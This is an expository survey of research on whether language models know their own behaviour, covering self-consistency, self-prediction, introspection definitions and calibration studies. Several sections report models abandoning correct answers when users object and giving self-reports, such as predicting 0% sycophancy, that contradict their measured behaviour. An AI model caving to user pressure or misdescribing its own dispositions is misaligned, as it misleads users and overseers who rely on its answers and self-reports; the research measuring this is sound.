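# Self-knowledge and self-consistency in the evaluation of language models

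## What is tested when a model is asked about itself

Users and developers often ask language models what they can do, how they would behave under pressure, and why they gave a certain answer. A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own behaviour, abilities, reasons or internal states. Researchers test whether self-reports are correct and publish the results under names such as introspection, self-awareness, self-knowledge and faithfulness. These names cover several abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

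*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), for example, tested whether models can predict their own sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It asked models how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objects, then measured how often they did. The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions sorted by subject, and each subject got its own rate. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, but its measured rates differed between subjects, so the prediction was wrong for at least one.

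The rate counts only questions that the model answered correctly before the user objected. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) follows the same rule and uses a separate term, "uninformed deference", for when a model gives up a wrong answer. Such a model may not have known the subject.

Suppose a user asks a model where the oxygen released in photosynthesis comes from. The model correctly answers that it comes from water, but switches to carbon dioxide when the user says this is wrong. A tester could now ask four different things.

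- **Does the model give the same reply each time?** The tester asks it ten times how often it gives in, and compares the replies. Agreement among a model's own outputs is self-consistency. A model that answers 0% ten times passes, however often it gives in.
- **Can it predict what it will do on this item?** The tester shows it the photosynthesis question and the objection, asks whether it would switch, and then runs the exchange. This is self-prediction.
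- **Does it know its rate across topics?** The tester asks how often it gives in on biology questions, or whether it gives in more on biology than on law. Such a rate is a disposition: how often a model behaves in a certain way across a family of situations.
- **Does it act on the reasons it gives?** The model may explain that the objection made it recheck the biology. The tester then asks it to recheck with no objection in sight. If it stays with water time after time, the rechecking probably did not cause the switch. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation describes what actually produced the answer.

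A model might correctly predict that it will switch its answer to the photosynthesis question but be unable to identify whether biology or law is its weaker subject. It might also correctly predict that it gives in on a third of biology questions but be unable to identify which ones.

The difference matters to anyone who relies on a model's statements about itself. A clinic that reads "I would not change a correct diagnosis because a patient disagreed" needs the model to rarely give in, and getting the same answer every time is no evidence of that. Blandfort and Pawar advise against treating "I would not" as reassurance.

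### Why one prompt can yield different answers

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. As *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes the procedure, the network first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then samples the next token, which means it draws one at random according to those probabilities.

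A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, give the example of a model that, when asked to name an animal, outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If each word is a single token and these figures are the probabilities at temperature 1, the formula gives about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2.

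At temperature 0 the program skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token. This removes most of the randomness, but *M-GATE* (2026) points out that when two tokens score almost the same, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order, and the rest of the response may then differ. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. The cause was how servers group requests for processing, and with software that removed this effect, all 1,000 completions were identical.

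So a model often doesn't respond the same way each time it gets the same item. If it switches its answer to the photosynthesis question in three runs out of ten, the best possible prediction is a 30% chance of switching. A 30% rate across biology could mean that the model always switches on 30% of the questions, or that it switches 30% of the time on every question. A perfect self-predictor could predict every item correctly only in the first case, because in the second the result varies from run to run.

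### What a model has to go on

A language model keeps no memory between calls. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes in a prompt and returns an answer. A chatbot seems to remember what the user said because the chat program sends the earlier messages along with each new one. The text the model receives is its context. When a user asks Llama how often it gives in during an argument, the model has no log of past arguments to look up unless someone has put one into the context.

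The context also affects how a test should be run. In a same-session test, the self-report is still in the conversation when the tester measures the behaviour, so it can influence what the model does. A separate-session test measures the behaviour in a new conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that self-reports about sycophancy were associated with behaviour in the same session, but that the link collapsed in separate sessions.

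After training a model on an enormous body of text, developers can finetune it by continuing the training on a small set of chosen examples. This adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. Researchers have finetuned models to teach them about their own behaviour, but Blandfort and Pawar found that the training also changed that behaviour, so a finetuned model partly described how it had behaved before finetuning.

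A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Prompting for these steps can greatly improve accuracy. Van Duijn and colleagues report a rise from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The steps also look like an account of how the model reached its answer, but an improvement in accuracy does not mean that the account is faithful.

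Internal activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it turns a prompt into the next token. They differ on every run, while the weights stay fixed after training. Ordinary users never see the activations, but researchers can read and alter them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the activation pattern for a chosen concept while a model was running and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Because he had put the concept there himself, he could check the model's self-report against a known fact about its internal state.

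Activations may also explain why knowing a single answer is so different from knowing a rate. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of one answer is present in the activations of the run that produces it, so training could connect a self-report to it. A rate across many situations is not present in any single run and exists only in the weights, as a way of responding. They did not test this interpretation directly, but if it is right, a model could be good at self-prediction and still have no comparable way to find out its own dispositions.

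### Correlation as a score

To score a model's statements about its rates, researchers usually compare the stated rate with the measured rate for each subject and compute the Pearson correlation, written r. With ŷᵢ for the stated and yᵢ for the measured rate in subject i, and m̂ and m for their averages,

r = Σ(ŷᵢ − m̂)(yᵢ − m) / √( Σ(ŷᵢ − m̂)² · Σ(yᵢ − m)² ).

The result lies between −1 and +1. It is high when the model's figures are higher for subjects in which it actually gives in more often, and near 0 when its figures are unrelated to how often it gives in.

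Correlation ignores the overall level. If a model's estimates for three subjects are 10%, 20% and 30% and the true rates are 40%, 50% and 60%, r is a perfect +1 although every estimate is 30 points too low. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also report the average size of the error and whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. Noise in the measured rates keeps r below +1 even for a perfect predictor.

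Llama predicted 0% every time, so its correlation is undefined, and the researchers count it as 0. When they showed Llama the exact questions and asked again, the correlation rose to +0.20. Averaging other models' measured rates gave +0.37, so those rates were a better guide to Llama's weak subjects than its own predictions.

### The same words for different things

The literature has no settled vocabulary here, and "introspection" is the least settled term. If Llama had correctly answered "20% in law, 5% in mathematics", that would count as introspection under some definitions but not others.

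Binder and colleagues say that a model introspects when it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not report. Llama's reply could qualify under this definition. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) require an accurate description of an internal state or mechanism, and a causal process that links the state or mechanism to the description. They call this definition "lightweight". Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) consider it too weak in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They give the example of a patient whose temperature is taken during the night and who is shown the thermometer reading when he wakes. The patient can correctly say whether he has a fever, but he has not introspected, since anyone else could have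 read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require the model's way of learning about its internal states to be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

Lindsey would not call Llama's reply introspection. He wants to reserve that word for a model's access to its own internal states, and proposes "self-modeling", "self-knowledge" or "self-simulation" for correct statements about how a model would respond. For him, a model's description of an internal state must also meet four conditions to count as introspection. It must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state, and that influence must run inside the model rather than through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, rather than merely produce the word the state makes likely. *Can LLMs Introspect?*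 (2026) states that introspection "is not a univocal notion".

The term "self-consistency" can also cause confusion because papers use it in different senses. Binder and colleagues, who finetuned models to predict their own answers, write that introspection "can be viewed as a form of self-consistency", meaning agreement between a self-report and the property it reports. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that existing tests of faithfulness measure only the self-consistency of outputs, rather than faithfulness. Someone who took the term to mean the same thing in both papers would conclude that tests of faithfulness measure a kind of introspection, which neither paper claims. Self-consistency is also the name of a popular method, more clearly called "majority voting", that has nothing to do with self-reports.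 As van Duijn and colleagues explain, it samples several chains of thought for one problem and takes the most common final answer.

"Self-knowledge" often means something narrower than accurate information a model has about itself. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) uses it for a model's ability to tell tasks it can do from tasks it cannot. To improve that ability, the model is trained on tasks it writes itself and judges feasible or infeasible, a step the paper calls "introspection". The model then judges each task eight times, and the reward is the share of those judgments that match the majority. This measures only agreement, so a model that wrongly called a task feasible all eight times would get the full reward. The trained models improved on an outside test with answerable and unanswerable questions, so the method may well teach more than consistency.

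*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines four equally weighted parts into one score for "self-awareness". Three test whether a model can tell which questions it is able to answer, whether it recognises what is impossible for something like itself, and whether it can pick out its own writing. The fourth measures how consistently the model answers questions such as "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?" when asked each one ten times. The score for each question is the sum of the squared shares of the distinct answers, so ten answers of vanilla give 1, while five of vanilla and five of chocolate give 0.5. The answers don't have to be true, so Llama's 0%, repeated ten times, would also score 1. A tester could raise most models' scores on this part by lowering the temperature.

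## Agreement among a model's own answers

A test of self-consistency needs at least two outputs from the same model and a rule for deciding whether they match. It needs no answer key, so a tester can run it even on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, state the usual definition. Write g(p) for the model's response to prompt p at temperature 0, and p ~ q when two texts mean the same. A model is self-consistent if

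p ~ q implies g(p) ~ g(q), for all prompts p and q.

This definition requires that prompts with the same meaning get responses with the same meaning. Chen and colleagues doubt that any model could do this for all the prompts they want to cover, so they report the share of tested pairs that match. Other researchers compare outputs that the definition doesn't cover, such as two random samples for one prompt. The table shows the main kinds of comparison, using the photosynthesis question.

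| Kind of agreement | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | Answer to "Where does the oxygen released in photosynthesis come from?" | Answer to the same question, sampled again |
| Paraphrases | Answer to the same question | Answer to "Photosynthesis releases oxygen. What is its source?" |
| Hypothetical and actual answer | Answer to the same question | Answer to "What would you say if someone asked you where the oxygen comes from?" |
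| Whole problem and substituted steps | Answer to "What is the formula of the substance that supplies the oxygen?" | Answer to "What is the formula of water?", after the model has named water as the substance |
| Producing and judging | The answer "water" | Reply to "Is 'water' the right answer?" |

A model that consistently treats carbon dioxide as the source could pass all five comparisons. In a more extreme example from *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a model could describe a perfectly coherent world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre.

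### Repeated samples

Suppose a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ and each sample is independent of the others. Two samples are both answer i with probability pᵢ², so the chance that they agree is

A = Σᵢ pᵢ².

For the model that names a cat, a bear or a bat with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability that two samples agree is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Someone who knows these probabilities can best guess the next animal by always saying "cat", which is right 60% of the time. The best guess is right at least as often as two samples agree, because Σ pᵢ² can't exceed the largest pᵢ.

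Testers have to estimate A from a limited number of samples. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) averages agreement over every pair of samples. AwarenessBench's sum of squared shares is slightly higher because it also counts each answer as agreeing with itself. When ten answers split evenly between vanilla and chocolate, the squared shares sum to 0.5, but only 20 of the 45 pairs agree, or 44%. With ten samples from the animal model, the squared shares would average 0.514 instead of 0.46.

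The figure also depends on how many samples have to match. Three samples from the animal model all agree only 24% of the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) used this stricter count for models that judge other models' responses. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the most consistent judge, Alibaba's Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has two small models score each response from 0 to 100 three times, and counts how often all three scores are identical. By this measure, a model that gives 70, 71 and 70 is inconsistent, while one that gives 40 three times is consistent even if human raters gave 90. The study therefore measures agreement with human raters separately.

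### Paraphrases

At temperature 0, repeated samples mostly agree, but rewording a question can still change the answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested this on 13 models with two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite each question several times. They then discarded rewrites that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the checks 92–98% of the time.

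Rewording typically changed a model's overall accuracy by less than five percentage points. Yet in the worst case, more than 47% of the question sets contained conflicting results, such as a correct answer to one wording and a wrong answer to another. For example, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, both with the original wording and when the researchers took its most common result across wordings. The two results differed for 23% of the questions, but the scores matched because the model lost as many correct answers as it gained.

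Stronger models were more consistent, but not completely so. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems as originally worded, yet had conflicting results on 15% of them. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models were more consistent, and so were models that wrote a long chain of thought.

A model can also have a low rate of conflict because it fails every time. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had conflicting results on only 4% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but it answered only about 1% correctly. In a further experiment on part of the same set, it declined to answer 95% of the questions. Faghih and colleagues sorted answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so their rates for these questions don't count disagreement between wrong answers. If the correct answer is Paris, a model that answers Lyon once and Marseille the next time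 is counted as consistent.

### Hypothetical answers

Chen and colleagues introduced the term "hypothetical consistency" for a match between what a model says it would answer and what it does answer. They had four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, now several generations old, continue 400 passages from Wikipedia and 400 openings of everyday conversations. They then asked a model to identify its own continuation among five options, each one to six words long. Of the other four options, three came from the other models and one came from the original text. After a sentence about a quilt begun in 1856, for example, the largest model, davinci-003, had to recognise "notable figures whose" as its own continuation among options such as "notable quilt authors".

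The three smaller models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, while davinci-003 scored 26–31% on Wikipedia and 30–37% on the conversations. In a separate run, GPT-4 scored 59.9% on the conversations when the continuations were six words long, but only 17.9–27.4% on Wikipedia.

GPT-4's better result is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues never put continuations by two of their strongest models into the same question, because those models often wrote identical ones. GPT-4 therefore only had to tell its own words from those of much weaker models and a human writer, and might have done so by picking the most polished option. On the other hand, the scoring could be too strict, since a model got no credit if it wrote out its continuation instead of giving the letter.

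Newer models can still fail to predict their own answers when the hypothetical situation leaves out something they have just read. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, plus one that mentioned neither. They measured each answer as the log odds of "yes" against "no". Mentioning race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answer by 3.85 on average. When they asked the model to estimate what it would have decided without that information, its estimate was 9.24 away from its actual answer without it. For Qwen the two distances were 1.34 and 5.46, so both models would have come closer by ignoring the instruction and answering as usual.

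The researchers then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. A model can use it to send the prompt without the race and gender and see what it would have decided, instead of having to predict it. When asked for such an estimate, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%.

### Whole problems and their steps

Chen and colleagues also tested "compositional consistency". They gave models arithmetic expressions such as (2 × 3) + (6/2) and asked for the value of each part and of the whole. If a model answered 6 for the first part, they then asked it for 6 + (6/2). The model passed if it got the part right and gave the same final answer both times. Every model passed less than half the time on arithmetic. On a second task, which was to turn questions about geography into database queries, every model passed less than 65% of the time. In 90% of the arithmetic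 failures, the model had solved the part correctly but its two final answers differed. A model has to solve the part correctly to pass, so the score partly measures skill at arithmetic.

Bottman and colleagues dropped that requirement and tested newer models on two-step questions from four datasets. They compared a model's direct answer to a question such as "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" with the answer it reached step by step, where each answer was substituted into the next question. Across twelve models, those whose two answers agreed more often were more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94.

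Agreement across ten sampled chains of thought, which researchers often use to gauge a model's confidence, did as well on two of the datasets (0.93 and 0.87) but much worse on the other two (0.43 and 0.46). Bottman and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong model repeats its answer just as a confidently right one does. Working through the steps can expose the error if it leads to a different answer. In five models that reason at length before answering, the two kinds of agreement correlated at only 0.39 across questions, so a tester who measures one still knows little about the other.

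### Producing an answer and judging it

Many questions have more than one good answer, so a model can be consistent without repeating itself. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) assumes that a model has a set of answers it treats as valid. The model is consistent if it accepts exactly those answers when judging and gives only those when answering. The animal model agrees with itself in only 46% of pairs, but it still counts as consistent by this measure if it accepts "cat", "bear" and "bat" as animals and rejects "chair".

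Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models from five companies on 491 concepts, such as heart attack or Bayes' rule. They had a model produce something with a specified property, then asked the same model in a fresh prompt whether the property was there. In one of the twelve tests, the model writes an example of a concept and judges whether it is valid. In another, it answers a question correctly but with incomplete reasons, then judges whether the reasons are incomplete. In a third, it names an example, lists the example's attributes, and judges whether the example has them all. Google's Gemini 2.5 chose the six-yard line in a football stadium, listed attributes such as "clearly marked", and then answered that the line did not have all the attributes on its list.

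A model that answers yes or no at random would agree with itself half the time, so the researchers correct for chance. If C is the share of cases in which the model agrees with itself and c is the share expected by chance, the corrected score is

(C − c) / (1 − c),

which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The average over all ten models was 0.89 for judging their own valid examples, but −0.08 for recognising their own incomplete reasons, slightly worse than chance. Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers ran 200 cases five times each, on average 92% of the runs gave the most common result for that case. So a model can reject its own output and do so reliably.

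Mancoridis and Hitzig then asked whether consistent models are safer to use. They measured how often each model repeated a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After controlling for each model's score on medical exam questions, they found that the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. An increase of 0.1 in the consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

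This finding calls for some caution because the comparison rests on ten models (p = 0.036) and, within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The link also became much weaker when the researchers removed the test with incomplete reasons. In most of the twelve tests, "yes" is the consistent reply, so a model that always answers yes would get a perfect score on those tests, even after the correction for chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate a tendency to answer yes from consistency.

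Their result seems to conflict with that of Bottman and colleagues, who found that consistent models were more accurate, but the two tests measure different things. In one, a direct answer and a step-by-step answer have to match in content, and an error in one of the steps will often make them differ. In the other, a model can answer "yes" either because it has checked its output carefully or because it approves every output.

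### Judgments that have to fit together

A model's answers can be inconsistent even when no two of them are supposed to match. For example, a model contradicts itself if it says that A happened before B, B before C, and C before A. Lin and colleagues asked twelve models for the order of every pair in sets of dates and places, then estimated what share of the answers they would have to reverse to get a consistent order. For dates, the share was 1–10% for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and 24–27% for the much smaller Llama-3-8B.

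Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, apply the idea to amounts of money. Some shopping and planning programs give a model a description of what a person likes and ask it how much that person would pay. Suppose the model says that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight A and $450 for flight B, and the airlines charge $350 and $380. Flight A is then worth $50 more than it costs, and B $70 more. If someone asks the model how much B's price could change before the traveller no longer minded which flight to take, it should say that B could cost $20 more. With v for the most the person would pay and p for the listed price, the rule is

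change in B's price = (v_B − p_B) − (v_A − p_A).

If the model says instead that B would have to be $15 cheaper, its two ways of answering recommend different flights.

The researchers asked six models 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, 15 times each. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each description of a person's preferences, and looked for the values that best fitted a model's average replies in each group. The typical remaining error was 1.6–6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments and 18.9–44.9% for hotels, but the hotel questions had a different structure, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Five models failed the statistical test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four.

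Qwen had fewer failures, but that doesn't make it the most coherent model. Its remaining error was the largest of the six models for flights and hotels, and the test is less likely to detect an error when replies vary more between calls.

In 48 comparisons, Ford and colleagues checked the stated price change against the one calculated from the two separate values. Depending on the model, the two differed by more than chance would explain in 42–88% of the comparisons, and in 2–12.5% they clearly favoured opposite offers. The comparisons use averages over 15 calls, so a model could give the same reply to each question every time and still fail. The researchers assume that an offer's value to a person is what the item is worth to them minus its price, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget. They also did not ask any real people, so they can't tell which of two conflicting replies is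 closer to what the person wants.

### Two imagined models

A model's self-reports can agree perfectly with each other and still be completely wrong. For example, a model might always say "I never give way" but give way every time. Its self-reports would agree across samples and paraphrases, and its behaviour would be just as uniform. A tester who measured only one of the two would find perfect agreement and miss the contradiction between them.

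Llama's repeated prediction of 0% came close to this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also provides evidence from a larger group of models. The models' ratings of their own guardedness had a correlation of −0.14 with human ratings of how cautious they were. The human ratings were reliable enough to reveal a strong link if there had been one. But the study compares models with each other, so it can't show how wrong any single model is.

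A second model might answer at random and correctly report its own odds. When a user objects to its answer about photosynthesis, it keeps its answer with probability 0.6, switches to carbon dioxide with probability 0.3 and says it isn't sure with probability 0.1. Two runs agree only 46% of the time, even though its self-reports are correct. A model can therefore have self-knowledge even when its answers disagree. Its self-reports must still agree, because correct reports of the same fixed odds all give the same figures, but the first model shows that this agreement isn't enough for self-knowledge.

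Real models are poor at behaving like the second one. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) told six models to choose between two actions with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, the most advanced models chose the likelier action almost every time. When the probabilities were equal and the models could see their earlier choices, five of the six came close to an even split, but only by switching actions on 80–99% of consecutive decisions. A report of "50%" would be correct for such a model, yet an observer could predict most of its choices from the one before. The formula for A doesn't apply to these sequences because the choices aren't independent. When given a randomizer, the advanced models used it for every decision and picked the less likely action about as often as instructed.

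Hypothetical consistency measures self-knowledge as well as agreement, because the model has to predict its own answer. When a tester compares a model's answers to two paraphrases of a question about photosynthesis, the correct answer to both is a fact about plants, and neither output describes the model. The correct answer to "What would you answer?" is whatever answer the model would actually give, so it depends on the model. If the hypothetical answer agrees with the actual one, it is also a true statement about the model.

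Researchers give the same kind of test different names. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) asks models to predict the first, second or third word of their own answer and treats this as a test of introspection. Chen and colleagues treat a very similar task as a test of self-consistency. *Self-CTRL* (2026) extends the idea to explanations by training models so that what they say about their behaviour agrees with what they do.

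On such a test, the first imagined model predicts that it will keep its answer and is wrong every time. The second, if it has to name a single outcome, is right at most 60% of the time, and only 46% if it draws its prediction at random with the same odds as its behaviour. A low score can come from randomness as well as from poor self-knowledge. Testers can tell the two causes apart by asking for a probability, as Blandfort and Pawar did when they showed models the exact questions.

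A high score can also mislead when the questions have obvious answers. A model asked what it would say if someone wanted to know the capital of France can answer "Paris". The prediction is correct, but almost any model would say the same, so it gives little evidence that this model has information specific to itself. Questions without a single right answer are a better test. Lindsey describes an earlier experiment in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would follow, and all of them did only slightly better than chance.

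## Predicting one's own answer to a given prompt

In self-prediction, a model states a property of the output it would give to a specified prompt. For example, a tester might show a model a question about photosynthesis with four options (A is water, B oxygen, C carbon dioxide and D carbon monoxide) and ask whether it would choose either B or D. The tester then asks the photosynthesis question itself in a new conversation and checks whether the answer matches the prediction. This example comes from a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues, whose method later researchers have copied and disputed.

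Binder and colleagues ask a model about a property of its answer, such as its second character, whether it is an even number, whether it is either B or D, or whether it favours the option that makes more money. If they asked for the answer itself, the model could get it right by ignoring the words "Suppose you were asked the following" and answering the question after them. Its reply would match its real answer, but the tester would learn only that the extra words had not changed the answer. A model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" has to reply "u" when asked for the second character, which it would not write if it just continued the sentence.

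They also don't let the model write a chain of thought. If it could write "Lion" first, finding the second letter would be trivial. Without that step, the network has to choose the animal and find its second letter before it writes anything.

A property of an answer, such as its second character, can be easier to predict than the full answer. A model that answers "cat", "bear" or "bat" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 produces "a" as the second character 70% of the time, because "cat" and "bat" share it. Always predicting "a" is therefore right more often than always predicting "cat". Binder and colleagues avoided this randomness in their main experiments by measuring the actual answers at temperature 0.

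### Always guessing the commonest answer

Some properties of a model's answer can be predicted without looking at the prompt. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, anyone who always guesses "even" will be right 80% of the time. For each type of question, Binder and colleagues use the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer as their baseline, and they count a model's self-prediction as a failure if it doesn't beat that baseline. A tester who compared the 80% with the 50% expected from a coin toss would wrongly credit the model with knowing its answers to particular prompts.

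To reach the baseline, a model might still need to know that it usually gives even numbers. That would be knowledge of a disposition, but it would not help the model tell which sequences it completes with an odd number.

The baseline also differs between properties, so an average accuracy over many properties is hard to judge by itself. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing for a yes-or-no property that splits evenly, but it could be very good for the third character of a response.

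### Training models to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues recorded a model's answers to a large number of prompts and extracted properties from them. They then finetuned the model on 30,000 examples, each pairing a hypothetical question with the correct reply according to the record. The examples came from six datasets, and the researchers kept six others for testing so the model could not pass by remembering its training examples.

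Before this training, the models did about as well as the baseline. Afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on the test datasets, Llama 70B from 26.4% to 48.5%, and the older GPT-3.5 from 16.3% to 37.3%.

This improvement alone doesn't show that the models drew on anything beyond the examples. A model could learn from 30,000 examples what its answers tend to look like, and so could another model. The researchers therefore added a peer control, in which another model makes the same predictions about the target. They finetuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour and tested both models on Llama's answers to new prompts. Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted them correctly 31.8% of the time, although it was the more capable model.

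The reverse pairing gave a similar result. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for a Llama trained to predict it. If one model had been better at such puzzles in general, it should have been more accurate in both pairings. The effect was not equally strong in every model, as GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points over its peers.

Finetuning a model slightly changes its answers, so the peer learned from the answers Llama gave after its own training. This should have helped the peer, because the test used those same answers. The researchers also checked several other explanations:

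- **Too few examples.** GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%.
- **A confusing "you".** The peer's training questions asked about "your response" when they meant another model's. Replacing "you" with "another model" only raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.
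- **More predictable answers.** Self-prediction training might make a model's answers less varied. The advantage remained when the researchers chose prompts so that the answers were about equally varied before and after training.

These checks make it unlikely that the peer model predicted less accurately because it was poorly trained. But a model may still predict itself well merely because it resembles itself more than any peer does. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tests this objection on other tasks.

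### Odds and changed behaviour

The training examples contained only the answer a model gave at temperature 0, not how likely its other answers were. Binder and colleagues tested whether the trained models could still predict those probabilities. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled both the actual answer and the prediction 20 times at temperature 1. A perfectly calibrated version of the animal model would predict "a" in about 70% of the samples. On a held-out task about animals, Llama's average deviation from perfect calibration fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after self-prediction training, but only to 21.3 after cross-prediction training.

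This result is narrower than "calibration" may suggest, because the researchers inferred the odds from how often each prediction came up, and the models never stated a probability. GPT-4o also improved on other properties, but Llama's gains were smaller.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of a GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself. They finetuned it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. On new prompts where this changed GPT-4o's answers, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old answers.

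The results behind this average vary widely between properties. For questions about which ethical stance the model would take, 76.0% of predictions matched the new behaviour and 24.0% the old. For the third character of the response, the figures were only 24.9% and 18.3%. The test only includes prompts where the answer changed, so the two figures for a yes-or-no property must add up to 100%. This makes the 52-point gap for ethical stance less dramatic than it looks, but 76% is still well above the 50% expected from random guessing.

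Binder and colleagues call this indirect evidence. They think it unlikely that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would have changed in the same way on other prompts. Results were similar for GPT-4 but weaker for GPT-3.5.

### What the trained models could not predict

Even after training, GPT-4o was wrong about half the time. For some properties, including one as simple as the third word of its response, it still didn't beat the baseline. The models also did poorly at predicting longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. This kind of self-prediction would therefore be little help to a user who wants to know what a model will do over a long task.

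The models also could not detect when an opinion would bias their answers, so a user could not rely on them to warn of their own sycophancy.

The training also did not make models better at most other tests of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues tested the models on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which asks what a model is and what circumstances it is in. They also tested whether copies of a model could settle on the same answer without communicating, which should be easier for a model that has become generally good at predicting itself, since it could then predict its copies. Scores improved on one task that closely resembled the training questions, but not consistently on the rest.

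These failures limit what one can conclude from the main result. The models learned to predict certain features of short answers, and did so better than other models trained on the same examples, but they did not acquire a general ability to describe themselves.

### Newer models and other tests

Blandfort and Pawar repeated the self-prediction training in 2026 with four newer models and 30,000 examples of their own. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted properties of their answers on held-out topics.

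| Model | Before training | After training | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | 38.4% |

All four models improved, which replicates the finding that self-prediction is trainable. Gemma and DeepSeek also clearly beat the baseline before any training, unlike the models tested in 2024, although the two studies used different questions. Blandfort and Pawar did not train other models to make the same predictions, so they did not replicate the advantage that models had over other models in predicting their own answers. The training barely improved the four models' predictions of how often they behave in certain ways across situations.

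*Me, Myself, and π* tests models without finetuning them. In one task, ten models predicted a particular word of their response to a creative writing prompt. Accuracy ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some correct predictions may have been easy, because responses often open with the same few words, and the published results for this task don't include a baseline of always guessing the most common answer.

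*Me, Myself, and π* reports that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them across the benchmark's tasks (p = 0.021). This peer control is weaker than Binder and colleagues' because the peers were not trained on the target's answers. A peer that gives its own answer as its prediction will often be wrong when the two models would respond differently. Models could therefore predict themselves better than their peers do because they answer differently from each other, without having special knowledge of themselves.

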